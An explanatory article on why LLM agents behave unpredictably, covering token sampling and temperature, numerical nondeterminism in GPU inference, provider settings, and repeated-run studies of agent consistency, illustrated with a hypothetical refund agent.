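# Sources of uncertainty in LLM agents: probabilistic outputs, changing memory and variable execution paths

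## What an LLM agent is and where its uncertainty comes from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an LLM agent, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to fix code, deal with customers and research questions on the web. Programmers write the possible sequences of steps in ordinary software in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so the same request can lead to different steps and sometimes a different result. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), LLM agents are less deterministic and less predictable than other software agents, and in that respect more like humans than computers.

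This makes it hard to know whether an agent is working correctly. Operators usually monitor their software's availability, response time, number of errors and use of computing power. This monitoring suits programs that follow paths someone wrote in advance, but an agent can respond quickly, raise no errors and still refund the wrong customer.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's software combines the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools into a text called the context. The model reads the context and generates either an answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. A tool call is a request to outside software, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a search with particular search terms. The model cannot carry out the call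 itself, so the agent's software does this, appends the result to the context and passes the longer text back to the model, which generates again.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from request to final result. Its execution path, which many researchers call a "trajectory", is the ordered sequence of model calls and tool calls. Paths can be long, and Bolin warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. A trace is the stored record of a run's steps, with their inputs, outputs and timings.

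Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which later steps then use. Many agents also have an external memory, records outside the model that the software retrieves for use in later runs. An agent's memory state is everything in its context and external memory at a given moment.

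Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a cycle of states. At round r the agent has a state S, which comprises the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside environment. The model generates an output Y from that state, the software parses Y into an action A, the action brings back an observation O, and the software updates the state:

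S(r) → Y(r) → A(r) → O(r) → S(r+1)

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, use a similar model but divide the state into the log of the agent's own interactions, which the agent can access in full, and the database behind its tools, such as an airline's bookings, which it can access only through tool calls. An agent's answer can therefore be consistent with its whole context and still be wrong about the database. Oh and colleagues also treat actions and observations as separate random draws, because a customer's reply or a search result can vary even when the agent takes the same action.

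### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Much of the variation begins inside a single model call. A language model generates text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each new token it assigns a raw score z to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j

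Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for one action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to staff 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the exponential of 2.5 is about 12.18 and the four exponentials sum to about 19.13, so the lookup has a probability of 0.637. Other temperatures give other odds from the same scores:

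| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass to staff | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Runs can diverge even at the lowest of these temperatures. If an agent made ten independent choices with the probabilities in the first column, it would take the most likely option every time in only about a quarter of runs, since 0.869 to the tenth power is roughly 0.25.

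An unlikely draw often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent the software turns the text into an action. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a data agent filters a database for "active" customers in one run and for "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two queries look nearly identical but return different customers.

A run that uses sampling can in principle be repeated. Computers sample with pseudo-random number generators, which produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same value, called the seed. Two copies of a small model with the same seed, input and software will generate the same text. An operator can also set the temperature to zero, which makes most software take the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

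Neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees a repeatable agent. Nondeterminism, meaning different outputs from the same input and settings, can persist at temperature zero because of small numerical differences in how servers process requests. A seed also doesn't prevent a web page or a stock database from changing between runs. Some developers have also restricted the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which launched in October 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, does not let users change the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model.

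### One refund request, three runs

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. It has tools to look up an order, search the shop's policy, issue a refund and pass a case to staff, and its external memory holds notes about customers. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the item is faulty. A customer writes that headphones delivered six weeks ago have stopped working and asks for a refund, which the agent should issue. To test the agent, the shop gives it this message on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday, restoring the order database before each run but not the agent's memory.

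On Monday the agent looks up the order and searches the policy for "refund time limit". The search returns the 30-day rule, and the agent refuses the refund. If the model had sampled a few different tokens and searched for "refund faulty item" instead, the search would have returned the 90-day rule.

On Wednesday the agent words its query well and finds the 90-day rule, but its memory now contains the note "this customer claims often, send to staff" from a Tuesday conversation. The software retrieves the note into the context, and the agent passes the case to staff. Chance may have played no part, because the note changed the model's input even though the customer's message is the same as on Monday. With that note in its context, the agent might pass the case to staff a hundred times in a row.

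Staff delete the note on Thursday. On Friday the agent looks up the order, issues the refund and only then searches the policy, which happens to permit it. The customer receives the right amount. If the headphones had been six months old, the agent would have issued the refund before finding the rule against it.

All three runs end with a courteous message and no software error, and the shop would have to investigate each one differently to find out what happened. Hydari and Iqbal separate the layers at which variation enters and match each with a way of reproducing it. Monday's query resulted from sampling, so the shop could replay the call with the same context and seed, if its model provider supports seeds. A seed would not reproduce Wednesday's run, which requires the memory as it stood that morning. Friday's fault lies in the order of the steps, which the final answer often doesn't show.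 Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise developers to log the constructed context, each tool call and its result, and each update of the agent's state. They also recommend validating consequential actions before the software executes them. For the shop, that would mean a rule that blocks any refund until the agent has consulted the policy.

### Two lists of sources

The refund runs illustrate a claim that Moshkovich and Zeltyn of IBM make in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025), that agents bring distinctive forms of uncertainty from "probabilistic reasoning, evolving memory states, and fluid execution paths". They say memory adds to the variation because agents retrieve records by similarity, and because each copy of an agent accumulates its own knowledge until that copy is hard to update or replace. They also point to tools, which may change, vanish or appear while an agent is running,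 and to coordination between agents, which emerges from real-time interaction.

The claim is plausible, but the paper does not establish it. Moshkovich and Zeltyn's short vision paper, presented in the new ideas and emerging results track at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, proposes a framework for operating agents and contains no measurements of its own. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, an earlier paper from the same group (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025), reported 79% agreement that the non-deterministic flow of agentic systems is a major challenge. That figure measures what people find difficult, not how often runs diverge or which source of uncertainty makes them diverge. Measuring those would take experiments that repeat a task many times or change only the memory. The remark about tools is easier to confirm, since Bolin describes how outside tool servers can change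 their list of tools in the middle of a Codex conversation.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, came to the subject from the statistical study of confidence. They classified 120 papers and distinguished five sources of uncertainty:

- ambiguity in the task, as when an instruction has several valid readings;
- missing knowledge, where the model lacks a fact it needs or has an outdated version of it;
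- noisy tools and environments, which return unreliable, partial or contradictory information;
- accumulated error, where an early mistake carries over into later steps;
- transmission between agents, where one agent accepts another's confident claim and inherits the uncertainty behind it.

The first two are the classical statistical categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and Lin and colleagues add the others for agents. They keep the sources apart because each requires a different response. If the refund customer has bought two pairs of headphones and does not say which pair broke, the agent should ask. If the agent lacks the policy, asking the customer won't help, and it should retrieve the text or hand the case over. If a search result is doubtful, the agent should search again, and if it made an early mistake, it should return to the step where the mistake happened. A single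 confidence score does not show which of these responses is needed. Lin and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. An unreliable tool looks like a source of irreducible noise during a single call, but repeating the query may resolve the uncertainty.

The two lists overlap without matching row for row:

| Moshkovich and Zeltyn | Closest source in Lin and colleagues | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
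| Probabilistic reasoning | Missing knowledge, in part | Monday's wording of the policy search |
| Evolving memory states | Accumulated error, if a stored record is wrong | Tuesday's note decides Wednesday's case |
| Fluid execution paths | Accumulated error, if an early step misleads later ones | Friday's refund precedes the policy search |
| Tools that change at runtime | Noisy tools and environments | The policy search moves to an incomplete index |
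| Coordination among agents | Transmission between agents | A second agent approves a refund on the first one's word |
| No counterpart | Ambiguity in the task | A customer with two orders writes "refund my headphones" |

The two lists don't match because Moshkovich and Zeltyn name parts of the system that vary, while Lin and colleagues name reasons why a result might be wrong. Their five sources don't include sampling itself, because a random draw between two equally good queries doesn't make the result wrong. The list also leaves out memory, which Lin and colleagues treat as a stage of the agent's work at which uncertainty can arise, alongside planning, tool use and retrieval. Friday's run fits their list badly because its path was unsafe but its result was correct.

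*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about people who work alongside agents, offers another way to classify uncertainty, based on when it arises. Trajectory uncertainty unfolds within a run, epistemic uncertainty attaches to each output, and regime uncertainty arises between runs, when the "same" agent no longer behaves according to the same policy. Regime uncertainty is broader than evolving memory, because a model update, a rewritten instruction or a new tool can have the same effect. A shop that wiped its agent's memory every night would still face it whenever the provider changed the model. This paper is also conceptual. Several groups have reached similar categories by reasoning, which gives the categories some support but doesn't show how much each one contributes to what agents actually do.

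### Three meanings of uncertainty

In discussions of LLM agents, "uncertainty" can refer to variation between runs, the model's ignorance of the right answer, or the operator's inability to predict what the agent will do or verify what it has done. Researchers assess variation through consistency, which is how alike repeated runs of the same task are in result, path or cost. They often assess ignorance through calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of success. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The third kind, operational uncertainty, depends on what the operator monitors as much as on the agent.

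The refund agent's behavior can vary without making the outcome uncertain. For example, it might search for "faulty item refund" one day and "defective goods" the next, but both searches return the 90-day rule, and it refunds the customer every time. Operators can predict the refund and confirm it in the payment records, even though they cannot predict the wording of the search.

If the shop extends the limit for faulty goods to 120 days but forgets to update the agent's instructions, the agent wrongly refuses a claim for headphones that failed after 100 days. On a setup that always produces the same output, it gives the same refusal every time the shop repeats the test. An operator who compares the refusals with the new policy will see the mistake immediately.

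*GraphACM* (2026) compares the actions of agents across repeated runs, using three models on three benchmarks, and reports that more consistent behaviour was associated with greater success. However, on some tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agents repeated the same incorrect decision. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but it can be completely misleading on a particular task.

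Operational uncertainty can exist around an agent that has neither of the other problems. Even if the shop's agent has the current policy and takes the same correct path every time, operators who see only response times, error counts and its closing message, "Your refund has been issued," can't tell it from an agent that sends the message and issues nothing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. When a booking agent announces that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, the grader checks the records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the tool calls for an identity check and a refund of no more than 100. Friday's run would pass the check on the records because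 the refund exists. Someone would have to look at the order of the steps in the trace to discover that the agent paid first and read the policy afterwards.

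## Measurements of inference: why one prompt can give different outputs

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a trained model's output. Researchers can study variation here more closely than elsewhere in an agent, because they can fix the model, prompt and settings, repeat a single call many times and compare the outputs token by token. Some of the variation is deliberate, since sampling draws tokens at random. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic, and it persists with sampling turned off.

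### From scores to a token

Suppose the shop's refund agent is writing its policy search and has three candidates for the next token: "faulty" with a score of 2.0, "refund" with 1.5 and "time" with 0.5. The softmax formula turns these scores into the probabilities in the table. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which sum to 13.52. At 0.7, they are 17.41, 8.52 and 2.04, which sum to about 28.0.

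| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.622 | 1 |
| refund | 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.305 | 0 |
| time | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0 |

The odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the gap in their scores and T is the temperature. For "faulty" against "refund", the odds are 1.65 to 1 at a temperature of 1, 2.04 to 1 at 0.7 and 148 to 1 at 0.1, and they grow without limit as the temperature approaches 0. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting the system takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

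Operators can also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p set to 0.9, the sampler in this example keeps all three tokens at a temperature of 1, because the two most likely add up to only 0.878. At a temperature of 0.7, those two add up to 0.927, so the sampler drops "time".

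A simple sampler then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.547 selects "faulty", a draw between 0.547 and 0.878 selects "refund", and a higher draw selects "time". A seed fixes the draws, but the boundaries depend on the scores. If the draw is 0.5470 and a tiny change in the scores moves the first boundary from 0.5465 to 0.5475, the same seed selects "faulty" instead of "refund". A tiny change can also alter the token that greedy decoding selects when two tokens almost tie. Both methods are repeatable only if the server computes the same scores each time.

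### Why the order of addition matters

A model's scores come from very long sums of floating-point numbers. These numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so computers round as they add, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Near 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

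A common explanation for why the order changes from one call to the next is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, and whichever finishes first adds its part first. Yuan and colleagues describe roughly this mechanism. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He quotes their passage and argues that it misses the main cause. Horace He notes that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and return identical bits each time. The operations that generate text don't depend on which core finishes first, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs, but a user controls only one of those requests.

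### Other people's requests

Servers process requests from many users together, in a batch, to keep the GPU busy. Requests join as they arrive and leave as they finish, so the batch size depends on traffic. Kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide the work in whichever way is fastest for that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If the batch contains one request, two parts of the GPU share it and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four, each part handles whole requests and the total is ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits of the two totals can differ, so other requests in the batch can change a request's result even though no information passes between users.

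Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces of different lengths, and may either reuse stored intermediate results for text it has already processed or recompute them, as Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti*. This matters for agents because each call sends a growing context, and the server has often processed the earlier part before. Qin and colleagues compared scores from reused and recomputed results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Under default settings, the scores matched bit for bit in 3 of 14 comparisons with vLLM and 4 of 14 with SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models.

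### Repeated calls at temperature zero

Researchers noticed the effect in hosted models before they could explain it. In 2024, Atil and colleagues found that every hosted model they tested gave varying outputs at settings that should have been deterministic. Zhao and colleagues cite the study's most striking figure, that scores on a task could differ by as much as 70% depending on which of the repeated runs one picked. That figure compares extremes, so it overstates the difference between two ordinary runs. The models are also old now.

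Thinking Machines Lab could test a possible cause of this variation because it ran its own server. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

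The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical. Because only the kernels changed, this is strong evidence that the changing batches caused the variation in this setup. The test used only one prompt and one model, though, so the figure of 80 doesn't indicate how many different answers another prompt would produce. It also doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true.

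At the first split, fewer than 1% of the completions differed from the rest, yet by the end no single text accounted for more than 8%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of divergence by running 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, and comparing the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most answers had almost no further run of matching tokens. The model bases each new token on its earlier output, so a single changed word gives it a different text to continue. In an agent, the changed word may be part of a tool call, and the divergence can then spread through the remaining steps.

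### Hardware, precision and reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

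| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first figure, which the paper's abstract describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst scores. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On the larger MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

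A stable average can hide large changes in individual answers. On MATH500, 99.6% of that model's answers diverged between configurations in bfloat16, with the first difference after about 65 tokens on average. Far fewer diverged in FP32, though the paper gives 2.2% in its main text and 5.8% in its appendix. The length of the reasoning also varied. On AIME, its standard deviation was about 9,190 tokens for this model and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such variation would affect the costs of an operator who pays by the token, even if the answers stayed correct.

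Yuan and colleagues trace the instability to near-ties between the most likely tokens. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Reasoning models often have very small gaps between the probabilities of their top two tokens, and because their outputs are long, an early difference can affect more of the later text.

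Yuan and colleagues changed the configuration between runs, as happens when an agent moves to other machines or a provider reassigns its hardware, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept the machine fixed and let the batches vary. Yuan and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters in their 12 configurations, so the effects may differ in size for the much larger models behind commercial agents. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, names driver versions and library updates as other things that can alter the arithmetic.

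### The cost of determinism

Higher precision makes outputs far more repeatable, but Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles memory use and inference time compared with bfloat16. They propose storing the model in bfloat16 and converting each part to FP32 just before computing with it. This cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

Batch-invariant kernels give a firmer guarantee on fixed hardware but are slower because they can't use the fastest way of dividing the work. In the Thinking Machines test, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with improved batch-invariant ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calculates a 61.5% slowdown from those times and reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's own deterministic mode. The workloads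 differed, so comparing the two percentages gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

Later measurements found larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran a batch of 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and its throughput, the amount of text generated per second, fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Zhao and colleagues tested three much larger models and found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%. Some of these sources report extra time and others report lost throughput, so the table converts all the results to time.

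| Measurement | Setting | Time for the same work (normal mode = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Small model, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Small model, 256 requests, average | 1.3 |
| Gond and colleagues, 2026 | 11 requests, one deterministic | 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Three large models, worst case | 3.8 |

Two of the 2026 papers try to avoid batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens normally, then recompute a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size. If the tokens differ, the server returns to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction, and the server checks only requests that require determinism. CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, processes each prompt alone, then pads the generation batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Its throughput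 was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The padding is wasteful when few requests are active, so the method suits large offline jobs better than a shop's agent answering one customer at night. CoRun also doesn't guarantee identical outputs if the hardware, software version, number format or GPU count changes.

Even an official deterministic mode may not be fully deterministic. In September 2026 Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two models, comparing the raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations of mode and attention kernel gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test, including changes of batch size. A mismatch in the last bits doesn't necessarily change a token, and Qin and colleagues don't call these results bugs. Their own engine, Vosti,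 matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a machine-checked proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

### What commercial providers promise

Many companies rent their agent's model from a provider and cannot choose the kernels or see the batches. They have had two controls, temperature and seed, and providers are withdrawing temperature. Anthropic restricts it on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and had already warned in its programming library that results at a temperature of 0.0 would not be fully deterministic. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support a custom temperature or top-p and does not report token probabilities.

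Google's change is harder to notice. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores a custom temperature, so an operator who sets it to 0 gets no error and no effect. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* advises customers to control determinism through the amount of reasoning and a response schema (a template for the output). A schema can make the refund agent give an amount and a reason every time, but the amount can still vary.

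Providers that offer a seed usually make only weak promises about reproducibility. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes it as a best effort and does not guarantee deterministic output. Microsoft tells customers that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported backend configuration match. Cohere makes a stronger promise that the same seed will produce the same tokens, unless an under-the-hood update to the model invalidates the seed.

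That exception matters because the model behind a name can change. OpenAI said in its 2023 documentation that its server configuration might change a few times a year, and it provided a code called the system fingerprint so that customers could detect this. Some names, such as "chat-latest", are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI updated the model behind that name in August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. OpenAI also changes models to fix errors. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an error that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that read photographs of damaged goods could have behaved differently that week although its operator had changed nothing.

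These changes were announced, and changelogs don't record how often a provider alters a model without saying so. Operators can look for unannounced changes by sending the same prompts every day, but ordinary nondeterminism makes them hard to detect. A server that gives 80 different answers to one prompt will probably give a new one tomorrow even if the model hasn't changed. Operators therefore have to compare many answers from each day and look for a shift in their distribution. With deterministic inference, a single changed token would show that something in the system was different, but not what.

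### What a repeatable model leaves open

Qin and colleagues call a fixed model and deployment deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state produce bitwise identical scores at every position that both reach. They note that a system could meet this definition and still compute something other than what the model's designers intended.

The definition also covers only identical prompts. A deterministic model could handle "my headphones broke" correctly every time and "my headphones have stopped working" wrongly every time, so repeating one message is a poor test of it. Benchmarks that reword tasks measure how common such differences are. Suppose the refund agent finds the right policy for 70% of the ways customers describe this fault. Ten runs with one wording would all succeed or all fail, so the shop would see a success rate of 100% or 0%. It would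 have to vary the wording to discover the 70%.

Agents seldom receive the same context twice in any case, because it includes order records, search results and other text from a changing environment. OpenAI's Agents API has an optional setting that guarantees a difference by periodically giving the model the current time. GPT-6 Astra can keep working while its tools run and receive each result when it is ready, so a slow database can change what the model has read when it chooses its next action. Deterministic inference could reproduce such a run only if the operator had recorded every input and its arrival time, and supplied the inputs again in the same order.

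## Repeated-run experiments: how execution paths diverge

Deterministic inference can make a single model call repeatable, but an agent's behavior depends on a series of calls and on what its tools return between them. Researchers measure how much that series varies by running an agent many times on the same task, with the same model, instructions, tools and starting state, and comparing the execution paths. Any differences must then come from sampling or from numerical effects on the server.

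Most of these experiments use about ten runs per task, which is enough to reveal common differences but not rare ones. If an agent refunds customers before reading the policy in 5% of runs, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it (0.95 to the tenth power). More runs per task usually mean fewer tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, used 52 runs for each pairing it compared, but all on a single task.

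### Four measures on three refund runs

Suppose the shop sends its refund agent the message about the broken headphones three more times. This time it restores the agent's memory as well as the order database before each run.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up order 1042 | Search policy: "refund faulty item" | Refund order 1042, $60 | Refund |
| B | Look up order 1042 | Search policy: "defective goods" | Refund order 1042, $60 | Refund |
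| C | Look up order 1042 | Search policy: "refund time limit" | None | Refusal |

The simplest measure is the number of distinct action sequences. If only tool names are compared, there are two, because A and B share a sequence and C differs. If arguments are compared as well, there are three. The first point of divergence, the earliest step at which runs take different actions, also depends on whether arguments are compared. C diverges from the others at step 3 by tool name, but all three runs diverge from one another at step 2 when arguments are included.

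Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines two finer measures. Tool-sequence agreement uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tool names into another. The score for each pair of runs is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer list. A and B score 1 with each other. C lacks one of their three steps, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 with each of them, and the average over the three pairs is 0.78.

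Argument agreement compares two runs at each step they both reach. It divides the number of arguments the two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both calls. The three runs allow seven comparisons. The three at step 1 each score 1, the three at step 2 each score 0, and the one at step 3, between A and B, scores 1. The average is 4/7, or 0.57.

Neither measure reflects what the tools returned. At step 2, run A scores 0 against both B and C, although B's search found the 90-day rule, as A's did, while C's search led to a wrong refusal. Tool-sequence agreement can also mislead. Friday's customer received the refund, but that run scores only 0.33 against A because the agent paid before searching the policy, and swapping two steps counts as two substitutions. Run C scores 0.67 against A, although its customer did not receive the refund.

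### Consistency and accuracy across 8,000 runs

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, for a total of 8,000 runs at a temperature of 0.7. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. Each question came with ten passages, only two of them useful, and the agent could search for titles, retrieve a passage or finish with an answer.

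All four models varied, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Mehta then compared accuracy on "consistent" tasks, where a model used at most two sequences, with accuracy on "inconsistent" tasks, where it used four or more. The last column of the table repeats the comparison for easy questions only.

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct sequences per ten runs | Accuracy, consistent tasks | Accuracy, inconsistent tasks | Gap in points | Gap on easy questions |
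|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

The overall accuracy gaps are large, but a hard question could cause both the varying paths and the wrong answer. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy on it, and counted the 132 of 200 questions with an average of at least 80% as easy. On these questions the gap shrank for every model and vanished for Claude, which got over 90% right whether or not it was consistent.

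Mehta also calculated the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after controlling for difficulty. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta's abstract states that the gap "survives controls for task difficulty". That holds for three of the four models, though the remaining correlation is weak for GPT-5 and Llama. The control may be slightly too strong, because each model's own mistakes help define which questions are hard.

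On the 36 hardest questions, three models did worse on tasks where they were consistent. Part of this came from the scoring, which rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". With more tolerant scoring, all four models scored about 9 to 16 points higher on tasks where they were consistent.

Mehta checked the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that agents must fix. Each model attempted each of 50 tasks five times and could run any command it chose. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as on HotpotQA, with Claude varying least, then GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. However, this check measured only how much the number of steps varied, so two 50-step runs could take completely different routes and still count as alike. Mehta also had success rates for only ten of the 50 tasks, so the check provides little evidence about whether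 consistency is associated with success in coding.

### The same tools with different arguments

Yagubyan studied agents that use a wider range of tools, including contacts, email, a calendar and a product database. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input.

Tool-sequence agreement averaged 0.87 and argument agreement 0.69. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they gave them. Yagubyan suggests that training teaches models which procedure suits a kind of task, while the names, dates and search terms vary from one training example to the next, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The argument score also drops to 0 whenever two runs use different tools at the same step, so it partly reflects differences in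 tool choice.

Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered argument agreement from 0.72 for clearly specified tasks to 0.52. Tool-sequence agreement fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan recommends clarifying the task before switching to another model. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is based on only four ambiguous tasks.

Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. Model-task combinations with a tool-sequence agreement of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for the others, while argument agreement had no significant relationship with success. Part of the link between tool sequences and success comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent called every required tool. Leaving one out therefore lowered both agreement and success. For arguments, the scoring checked only whether key values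 matched an expected pattern, so rewording an email or writing "alice" instead of "Alice" made no difference.

Where mistakes are harder to recover from, a single tool-call argument can decide the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. At temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". Both called the same search tool. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

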